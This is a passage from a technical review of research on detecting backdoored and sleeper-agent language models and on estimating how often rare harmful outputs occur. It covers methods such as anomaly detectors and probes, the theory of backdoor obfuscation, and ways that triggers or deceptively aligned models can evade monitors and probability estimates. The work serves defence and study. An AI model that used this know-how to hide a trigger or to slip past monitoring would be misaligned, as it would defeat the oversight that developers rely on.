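Other detectors used attribution scores, which estimate how much each attention head affects the choice between "Yes" and "No" on a given prompt. These detectors keep each prompt's scores separate instead of averaging them over prompts, as circuit discovery does. With one common outlier measure, attribution scores did about as well as internal states on Mistral (0.850 against 0.846) and slightly worse on Llama (0.730 against 0.762). Attribution scores sometimes gave a weak signal where internal states gave none, but simply combining the two did not improve the results.

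The detectors also worked on questions where the faulty rule happens to give the right answer. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.83 on these and 0.79 on the rest. A monitor for unusual pathways should catch these cases, since the output alone doesn't show that the model used the faulty rule. But the detector may partly be recognising names. When Johnston and colleagues replaced the original two names with longer lists, detection became harder on most tasks.

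### Changing the weights slightly

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid internal states altogether. They ask whether the model's output on a new input depends on the same weights as its outputs on trusted inputs. The method has four steps:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights, all close to the originals.
2. With each copy, record the loss on every trusted input, which measures how strongly the copy disagrees with the original answer.
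3. Record the loss on the new input in the same way.
4. Calculate how closely the new input's losses rise and fall with the trusted ones, and flag the input if the correlation is low.

Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings. An altered copy that is worse at detecting wings will do worse on all ordinary aeroplane pictures at once. If a backdoor also makes the classifier answer "aeroplane" whenever it sees a checkerboard pattern, its answer on a picture with that pattern depends on other weights, so the loss on that picture changes independently of the loss on the ordinary ones.

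The theoretical argument concerns the curvature of the loss on trusted inputs. In sharp directions, a small change to the weights quickly makes the model worse on those inputs. In flat directions, it makes almost no difference. A hidden backdoor has to leave ordinary answers intact, so Keenan and colleagues argue that it must rely mostly on flat directions. For two inputs, the covariance of the losses is approximately

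$$\mathrm{Cov} \approx \sum_i \frac{g_i\,g'_i}{\beta\lambda_i + \gamma}$$

where $g_i$ and $g'_i$ are the rates at which the two losses change along direction $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the curvature in that direction, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are settings of the method. If one loss changes only along sharp directions and the other only along flat ones, every product $g_i g'_i$ is zero and so is the covariance.

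Real networks do not separate this cleanly. In a small image classifier with about 12,500 weights, it took 208 directions to account for 90 percent of the squared gradient on clean images and 1,605 on backdoored images. Keenan and colleagues derive a number that must exceed 1 for detection to work, and here it was 1.15. They acknowledge that the approximation behind the formula does not strictly hold for neural networks, so the argument is better read as an intuition than a proof.

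On BackdoorBench, a collection of backdoored image classifiers, defences are scored on how well they stop attacks, with a penalty for reducing accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5. When 5 percent of the training images contained the trigger, the best version that checks images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. When only 0.1 percent contained it, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59.

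On language models, the method was compared with four detectors that use internal states:

| Backdoor in Gemma 2 2B | Functional attribution | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.761 |

Developers or attackers can also optimise a model against a known detector. The largest language model in these tests had 8 billion parameters, and Keenan and colleagues leave open how well the method works on larger ones.

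### Simple probes for sleeper agents

An early success used a guess about what the model might represent instead of a set of trusted inputs. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) tried to predict when the models from *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave. The researchers took two short texts in which an assistant answers whether it is a helpful AI, once with "yes" and once with "no". They subtracted the model's internal state at the end of the "yes" text from its state at the end of the "no" text, then scored each new prompt by how far the model's state on that prompt pointed in the resulting direction.

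The two texts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. The score still separated the coding prompts that would produce insecure code from the other prompts, with an AUROC of 99.3 percent. The same procedure found nothing in a version of the model without sleeper-agent training.

Further tests made the result look less impressive. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3 percent. In the middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether the model was going to misbehave, so many crude methods could have detected this difference. The researchers suspected this strong signal might be a by-product of how they had planted the backdoor, and they left open whether a model that became deceptive without deliberate training would have such a strong signal.

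Later work supports this caution. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that the sleeper-agent models may have been too simple a test. Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe from common misconceptions and true statements, and it scored only 0.64 on Mistral.

### Comparing a model with an imitation

In a newer method, described in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal states on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the trained model has no opportunity to learn the hidden behaviour. The score for a new prompt is the difference between the two models' internal states, summed over the layers.

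One test model quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored 3.7 above. For a backdoor that required both a claim to work for the US government and a request for a policy position, triggering prompts scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts and near misses scored 3.7 above.

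The raised scores on near misses could help an auditor who has no triggered prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ordinary prompts by score and measured how close the relevant groups came to the top, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The result was 0.78 for the Harry Potter model and 0.40 for a sleeper agent with a fixed tag, compared with 0.18 and 0.17 for a random order. A separate model wrote the prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked it to include a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups, which is more plausible for Harry Potter than for a phrase like "Quartz ledger:".

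### Scanning a model for its trigger

Other methods try to recover an unknown trigger from the model before anyone uses it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that uses the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner prompts the model to repeat some of this text and looks for phrases that recur. It then ranks the phrases by how they affect the model's attention and output.

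*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent. AI News reports that the scanner also recovered working triggers for most of the models that had learned to write vulnerable code.

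The scanner mainly targets fixed phrases and works only if the model has memorised them. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model. Khilar's method does not need memorisation, because it reads the trigger from the weights without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the token it ranked highest in the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger. The two models tested had only a few hundred million parameters each.

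Triggers defined by meaning are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knows the harmful action and wants to find the circumstances that cause it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

### How many flags are real

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when triggered inputs are rare. Suppose one input in a million is triggered, and a monitor catches every triggered input but also flags 1 percent of ordinary ones. Out of a million inputs, the expected numbers are:

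| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary | about 10,000 | about 990,000 |

A service with a billion queries a day would get about 10 million flags, of which 1,000, or about one in 10,000, would be real. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from about 1% to one in a million.

Triggered inputs are still 100 times as common among the flagged prompts as in the original traffic. This could be enough if responding to a flag takes little work, such as running a second automatic check, but not if a person has to read each prompt.

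A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose one input in a million is triggered. A detector that ranks every triggered input above 99 percent of ordinary inputs but below the other 1 percent has an AUROC of 0.99, yet it raises at least 10,000 false alarms for each trigger it catches. Another detector with the same AUROC might rank 99 percent of triggered inputs above every ordinary input and the rest below them all, so it can catch 99 percent of triggers with no false alarms.

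Most tests are too small to tell such detectors apart. Keenan and colleagues used 313 clean prompts for their language models. A detector with no false alarms on 313 prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of just under 1 percent, the rate in the example above. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million ordinary prompts with no false alarms. A score of seven standard deviations is almost impossible to reach by chance if scores on ordinary prompts follow a bell curve, but extreme scores may be much more common than that.

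Running a second detector on the flagged inputs would reduce false alarms. If two detectors each had a 1 percent false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, only one ordinary input in 10,000 would set off both, and about one flag in 100 would be real. But their errors may not be independent. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on internal states tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between some pairs. The correlation between one such detector and one based on attribution scores was only 0.60, so that combination is more promising.

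Keenan and colleagues propose running their detector, functional attribution, only on prompts that a less compute-intensive detector has already flagged, partly to save compute. Functional attribution takes about 12 seconds per prompt on a high-end GPU for a model with 2 billion parameters. At that speed, checking a billion prompts a day would take about 139,000 GPUs. If the first detector flagged 1 percent of them, checking only those would take about 1,400.

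### Harmless novelty and familiar-looking triggers

These methods can flag harmless inputs that the model processes in a way the trusted set does not cover. ARC gives the example of a model trained only on days when nobody tries to rob the vault. If the model later predicts that the diamond will stay on camera because a clever defence stops a robber, the reason for its prediction is new, and the monitor may treat it like camera tampering. Keenan and colleagues showed a backdoored classifier harmless photographs of house numbers, which it had not been trained to recognise, and these formed clusters far from both the clean and the triggered images.

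Other inputs are harmful but look ordinary inside the model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal state resemble its state on harmless requests. A monitor that measures distance from harmless requests could therefore score the request lower with the trigger than without it. The language probes that Kulumba and colleagues trained on Gaperon's middle layers also failed to detect its French trigger, which reuses components for ordinary French.

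Functional attribution may also have trouble with shared components. Its theoretical argument assumes that a backdoor mostly uses weights that ordinary inputs do not depend on. If a trigger only redirects ordinary components, the losses on triggered and trusted inputs should rise and fall together to some extent. The signal would then have to come from the part of the pathway that detects the trigger.

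Lowering the threshold catches more triggers that look ordinary but also flags more harmless novelties, and raising it does the reverse. Researchers could instead add more unusual inputs to the trusted set, but they would need to know those inputs are safe. In one image test, when 5 percent of the trusted images contained the trigger, the AUROC of functional attribution fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for one version of the method and from 0.997 to 0.878 for another.

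### When detection is possible in theory

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. The functions in the game map every input to 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$, which must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger and may differ from it on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
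4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The defender can inspect the whole function but does not know the original. The trigger has to be chosen at random, because an attacker who knew it in advance could choose an original function that was already odd at that input. The backdoored function would then look no stranger than the original.

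Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the functions are, measured by their VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which the functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, functions that answer 1 to every number above some cutoff and 0 to the rest have a VC dimension of 1. They can give either answer to a single number, but they can't answer 1 to a smaller number and 0 to a larger one.

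If the VC dimension is $d$ and the defender has unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "proportional to, within constant factors". The defender can be nearly certain of winning only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. Rarity therefore helps the defender here, although it makes a trigger harder to find by sampling. A function that changes its answer on very few inputs has to be strange for its class, and that makes the change easier to recognise once the defender has the triggered input.

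The defender relearns the function from random examples and checks whether the relearned version gives the same answer on the suspicious input. Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. The defender takes about 200,000 examples, which have only an 18 percent chance of including an input that the attacker changed. A function learned from them gives the wrong answer on a new input at most 0.5 percent of the time. The defender repeats this with fresh examples and takes a majority vote.

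In this example, the proof limits the false-alarm rate for an unmodified function to 1 percent. That error is small in the game, where the defender receives a triggered input half of the time. If only one input in a million were triggered in ordinary use, the same limit would allow about 10,000 false alarms for every triggered input. The actual rate could be much lower, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

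The theorem also implies little about large language models. The VC dimension of a neural network architecture is generally at least comparable to its number of weights, so with billions of weights, $\varepsilon$ would have to be far below one in a billion. The guarantee covers even the least predictable function the architecture allows, and a trained model may be much more predictable than that.

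The general strategy also takes exponential time to run. A fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the functions from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defence can do noticeably better than guessing on general computer circuits of reasonable size. The attacker can scramble the backdoored circuit so that a defender who has the full circuit and the trigger still can't recognise the backdoor in a reasonable time.

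For some simpler functions, the defender can succeed just by looking at how the function computes its answer. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. To treat one rare input differently, the tree has to apply many tests to it. If inputs are random strings of bits, only about one in a million reaches any given leaf 20 tests deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1 percent of inputs reach a leaf that deep or deeper, so the defender can flag any input that does. This takes one run of the tree and no other examples.

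Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defences for other kinds of function, but their example shows why checking each component separately may fail. The original function outputs 1 when the last two bits of the input are both 1. The backdoored function also outputs 1 when every bit except the last is 1. The obvious formula for the backdoored function has a part that is active only when all those bits are 1, so the trigger stands out. An equivalent formula spreads the same calculation over many steps. Each combination of values that a step can receive then occurs on at least an eighth of random inputs, so no single step receives anything unusual when the trigger arrives.

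The game is an imperfect model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system cooperates only while it sees signs that it is in training. That behaviour would arise from the training process itself, not from an attacker who inserts it at a random trigger, so a defence that relearns the function might learn the same behaviour again. But developers would have the training data and a record of the whole process, which Christiano and colleagues suggest might reveal a trigger even if it is hidden in the finished model.

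## Estimating how often rare harmful outputs occur

A monitor can flag a triggered prompt only once someone sends it. Before release, a developer may want to estimate how often a model will produce harmful outputs, even without knowing what causes them. Ordinary testing can measure this rate for common failures but requires a very large number of samples for rare ones.

### The cost of random testing

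If a share $p$ of prompts produces a harmful output, the chance that $n$ random prompts include at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a failure occurs with probability $p$ on each randomly sampled prompt, a developer needs about $3/p$ independent tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A failure that occurs once in a million prompts therefore takes about three million tests to find with that probability. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one per billion uses, a developer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

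Measuring the failure rate takes even more tests than finding one failure. With $n$ tests and a failure rate of $p$, the relative standard error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so measuring a one-in-a-million rate to within 10 percent takes about 100 million tests. Certifying an average does not remove the need for these tests, because a failure this rare barely changes the average.

### Low probability estimation

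Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define low probability estimation as the problem of estimating

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[C(M(x)) = 1]$$

when this probability is too small for random sampling. Here $M$ is the model, $\mathcal{D}$ is a formally specified distribution of inputs, and $C$ is a yes/no test of the output.

Their experiments used small transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight input distributions, such as hexadecimal strings and random Spanish tokens, and drew each token independently. The rare event was the model giving its highest logit to one chosen token. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, then picked 256 tokens per model and distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about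 65,000 times, too few for random sampling to be useful.

### Searching for inputs and correcting for the search

Importance sampling does for inputs what Asiaee's sampler did for interventions. It draws them from a second distribution $q$, in which the event is more common, and weights the results to correct for this. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of input $x$, then

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[C(M(x)) = 1] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,C(M(x))\right]$$

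Suppose "Quartz ledger:" opens one prompt in a million and always produces a harmful answer. A researcher who knew this could start half of 1,000 test prompts with the phrase. About 500 would produce harmful answers. Each would get a weight of 0.000002, which is the phrase's normal frequency (0.000001) divided by its frequency in the test (0.5). The estimated rate of harmful answers would be 500 × 0.000002/1,000, or one in a million.

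A researcher who doesn't know the phrase has to search for it. Wu and Hilton tested two search methods. The first uses gradients to find tokens that raise the target's logit on average, then samples those tokens more often, treating each position separately. The second repeatedly changes an input one token at a time, so it can find tokens that work only in combination. The first method did better on smaller models and the second did better on larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

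If the search finds no input that produces the event, the estimate is zero.

### Extrapolating from internal values

Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a rare output without using an example of it. Researchers run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to its internal values or logits, and calculate how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the output.

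A simple version uses the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit (target minus highest). Suppose the gap averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2. The target token has the highest logit when the gap reaches zero, which is five standard deviations above the average. If the gap is normally distributed, the probability of this is about 3 in 10 million.

Wu and Hilton also introduced quadratic logit decomposition (QLD). It splits the model's final internal vector into a part along one direction, chosen for the target token, and a remainder. It then combines the first part from each input with the remainder from every other input, treating the two parts as independent. This turns 65,000 real vectors into more than 4 billion synthetic ones, enough to include events with a probability of one in a billion.

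Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, which beat the simple version. The simple version was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

### Scoring the estimates

The ranking depends on how researchers score the estimates. The score that Wu and Hilton used is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer would not have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat{p}$, it is

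$$B(p, \hat{p}) = \int_p^{\hat{p}} (t - p)(t + \varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents an infinite loss at zero, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate that is ten times too low has about the same loss as one that is ten times too high. At $\alpha = 2$, the underestimate has nearly five times the loss of the overestimate. For any $\alpha$, the loss is smallest when the estimate equals the true probability, so exaggerating does not lower it. When averaging over tokens, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by $p^{\alpha-2}$, so that the same relative error adds about the same loss for rare and very rare events.

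### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu also introduced an estimation method based on multilevel splitting, which divides one rare event into a series of more common ones. Their version works on the model's final internal states:

1. Collect 2,000 states from ordinary inputs. Score each by the target token's logit minus the highest other logit.
2. Keep the highest-scoring 40 percent and copy them until there are 2,000 again.
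3. Move each state in small random steps that keep it plausible under a distribution fitted to ordinary states. Reject any step that takes its score below the current cutoff.
4. Repeat until the target token wins, then multiply the shares kept in each round.

If 40 percent of the states survive each of 15 rounds, the estimated probability is $0.4^{15}$, or about one in a million.

Parulekar and Liu compared this method with the earlier ones on the same models and distributions. These are the average losses for the four-layer model, where lower is better:

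| Method | Loss at $\alpha = 1.5$ | Loss at $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | 28 | 4,547 |
| QLD | 47 | 857 |
| Importance sampling, replacing tokens step by step | 380 | 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, positions treated separately | 707 | 538,000 |

Splitting did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. QLD did best when underestimates were penalized more, because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling moved from first place to last, mainly because it often returned estimates of zero, which were not adjusted. Parulekar and Liu had also corrected an error in the QLD code, which improved QLD's results.

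Splitting's lead at $\alpha = 1.5$ is less certain than it appears in the table. In the two-layer model, splitting nearly tied with QLD, and removing the tokens with the least reliable true probabilities weakened its lead further. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its "true" probability has a standard error of about 48 percent of its value.

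### Why whitened values mislead

QLD whitens the internal vectors before splitting them, which means rescaling and recombining their values so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The whitened values can still depend on each other.

Suppose two internal values are each zero on 99 percent of inputs and +10 or −10, with equal probability, on the other 1 percent. The model outputs the target token only if both are +10. If the two values are never nonzero on the same input, the model never outputs the token. If they are always nonzero together but their signs are independent, it outputs the token on 0.25 percent of inputs. The correlation is zero in both cases. Treating the values as independent gives an estimate of 0.005 × 0.005, or 25 in a million, which is too high in the first case and one hundredth of the true rate in the second.

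Parulekar and Liu found that QLD's errors were mostly overestimates, especially for the rarest events. Their own method does not fully avoid this problem because its fitted distribution also treats the whitened values as independent.

The estimates also depend on the assumed shape of the tail. Parulekar and Liu normally use a distribution that makes extreme values fairly common. On 12 difficult tokens from the hexadecimal inputs, one of its estimates was at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 11 of the 12 for a normal distribution. Ordinary inputs contain few extreme values, so they provide little evidence about which shape is right. The method may also reach extreme states that no possible prompt could produce.

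### Full answers and larger models

Harmful behaviour usually takes more than one token. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed query when its answers are sampled. They steer the model to make harmful answers more common, sample from the steered model, and reweight each answer to reflect its probability under the original model.

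A query can look safe and still occasionally produce a harmful answer. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6 percent of the answers were harmful. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Each estimate applies only to the query tested. Rewording a query, even without trying to defeat the model's safeguards, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, and adding a trigger could change it far more.

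*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies multilevel splitting to prompts in a way that requires no access to the tested model's internals. The method generates 200 random numbers and converts them into a 40-token prompt using the token vectors of a small public model. Changing the numbers slightly gives a related prompt, so the method can move towards prompts that produce more extreme answers.

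Researchers studied runaway length and repetition, which waste computing power but are not harmful content. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they estimated from 3,700 runs that about 1 in 3,000 of the prompts studied would produce an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was about 1 in 76. In four settings with open models, the method's average estimates agreed with ordinary sampling, but these checks did not cover much rarer events.

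### The choice of prompts and the test for harm

An estimate applies only to the declared distribution of prompts. When Eshra and colleagues used a different model to generate the prompts, some estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nvidia model, the share of prompts that produced runaway answers was 55 percent with one set of token vectors and 0.9 percent with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading their figures as rates in real use.

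Backdoors make this problem worse because the attacker knows the trigger. The attacker could start every prompt with a phrase that ordinary users never type, so a correct estimate for ordinary users would be of little use in predicting how often the attacker gets harmful outputs. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give every possible prompt some probability. But if the opening tokens are drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary of Khilar's model, a particular four-token phrase has a probability of about one in 6 × 10¹⁸. The estimate would have to be accurate for probabilities that small, and the definition of harm would have to be strict enough that the model could not produce a matching output by accident.

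The methods also need a way to recognise harmful outputs. A single token is easy to check, but full answers are harder, and Angell and colleagues use another model to judge them. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 and the true rate of harm is one in a million, the estimate will be about 100 times too high. A judge that cannot recognise subtle vulnerabilities in code will make the estimate too low, no matter how many answers it checks.

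### Forecasting from the most extreme queries

Jones and colleagues forecast the risk of a large deployment from a small set of queries. They first measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. Queries that produce no harmful answers in testing can still differ in this probability: one might have a one-in-a-billion chance and another one in a trillion. For a specified answer, researchers can calculate the probability directly from the model's token probabilities.

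The method converts each elicitation probability $p$ to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory suggests that, far enough into the tail of many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. If $Q(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, then

$$\ln \frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extend the line.

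Suppose that in a set of 1,000 queries, the top 1 percent have elicitation probabilities above $10^{-10}$ and the top 0.1 percent have probabilities above $10^{-9}$. From the first threshold to the second, $-\ln p$ falls by 10 percent, from 23.0 to 20.7. The straight line implies that it falls by another 10 percent with every further tenfold increase in queries. For 100,000 queries, $-\ln p$ would be about 16.8, so the forecast probability for the worst query is about 1 in 20 million. For a billion queries, it is about 1 in 60,000.

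The main tests used generated queries that asked Claude models how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a wider range of tests of the worst query, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, and 34 percent of all forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time.

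These results are good for a line fitted to ten points, but the largest deployments tested were only about 1,000 times the size of the evaluation set. The method also assumes that the evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that the ten highest scores already follow the straight line.

### Exact-match triggers

A trigger that requires an exact phrase can violate that last assumption. Suppose two models are identical except that one always gives a harmful answer when a prompt opens with "Quartz ledger:". If none of the 1,000 test queries opens with the phrase, both models have the same elicitation probabilities on those queries and so receive the same forecast. In the example above, that forecast is a probability of 1 in 60,000 for the worst of a billion queries. If one of the billion opens with the phrase, the true probability for the backdoored model is close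 to 1.

Activation extrapolation fails in a similar way. Suppose the harmful token's logit is normally 10 below the highest logit, with a standard deviation of 1, but a phrase used in one prompt in a million raises it by 15. The true probability that the harmful token has the highest logit is about one in a million. A normal distribution fitted to prompts without the phrase gives an estimate below $10^{-23}$.

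Splitting and importance sampling can succeed if partial versions of a trigger have partial effects. This holds for the runaway answers that Eshra and colleagues studied, because an answer can grow to 1,000 and then 8,000 tokens on its way to 20,000. The cutoffs for Sonnet rose in roughly these steps. If "Quartz" alone does nothing, however, finding it gives no indication that the search is halfway to the trigger. The French trigger in Gaperon-8B came close to having no effect when Kulumba and colleagues scrambled its tokens.

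Triggers defined by meaning are more promising. In the model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisoned fish recipes, many different prompts about the sea might raise the chance of a bad answer by different amounts, and those differences could guide a search.

Wu and Hilton, Parulekar and Liu, and Eshra and colleagues all measured outputs that arose without a planted trigger, so it is unclear how often these methods would fail on real backdoors.

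### Estimating probabilities from the weights

An alternative is to calculate the probability from the network's weights, without running the network on any inputs. Wu and Hilton give a theoretical example in which this works and searching for an input does not. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any text into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find a text that produces a chosen string, but treating the output as random gives the probability of that string as $2^{-256}$.

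That reasoning would be wrong for a backdoor that scrambles each prompt and compares the result with a stored string. The attacker made the stored string by scrambling a real phrase, so at least one prompt matches. The probability of a match then depends on how often people type that phrase, and it could be far higher than $2^{-256}$.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, developed a working method for a much simpler kind of network. Their method, cumulant propagation, starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution, including the average of each value, how pairs of values vary together, and how the distribution departs from a normal one. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but gives a more accurate estimate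 in wide networks.

They tested it on MLPs with 256 neurons per layer, random weights and normally distributed inputs, estimating how often an output value exceeded a high threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, the method had a relative error below 30 percent at probabilities of about 2 in a million, which is 100 times smaller than one in 5,695. It still beat the other methods they tried at probabilities almost 100 times smaller than that.

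These calculations are possible for random weights because the values in a wide random network are nearly independent. Training creates structure that breaks this assumption, and a backdoor is structure that someone chose deliberately. Wu and colleagues expect that calculations for trained or deliberately altered networks will require information about how the weights were produced, such as a record of training. They also leave open how to handle real text, which has no simple mathematical description.

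If researchers overcome these obstacles, developers could train a model directly to lower the estimated probability of harm, even if no harmful example appeared in training. Wu and colleagues have shown only that their estimates can guide the training of a tiny network to imitate another, and this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

### From an estimate to a pathway

Even a perfect estimate of how often harmful outputs occur would not show which components produce them. A rate of one in a million could come from a single trigger or from dozens of unrelated failures. The estimate also does not count cases where the model uses a harmful pathway but happens to give an acceptable answer.

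Importance sampling over inputs and the splitting method of Eshra and colleagues both produce harmful prompts when their searches succeed. Interpretability researchers could patch between each of these prompts and a harmless variant to trace the components responsible. Activation extrapolation and cumulant propagation estimate the rate of harm without finding a harmful prompt, so a developer who got a worrying estimate from them would still have to find an input that causes the harm before tracing the pathway.
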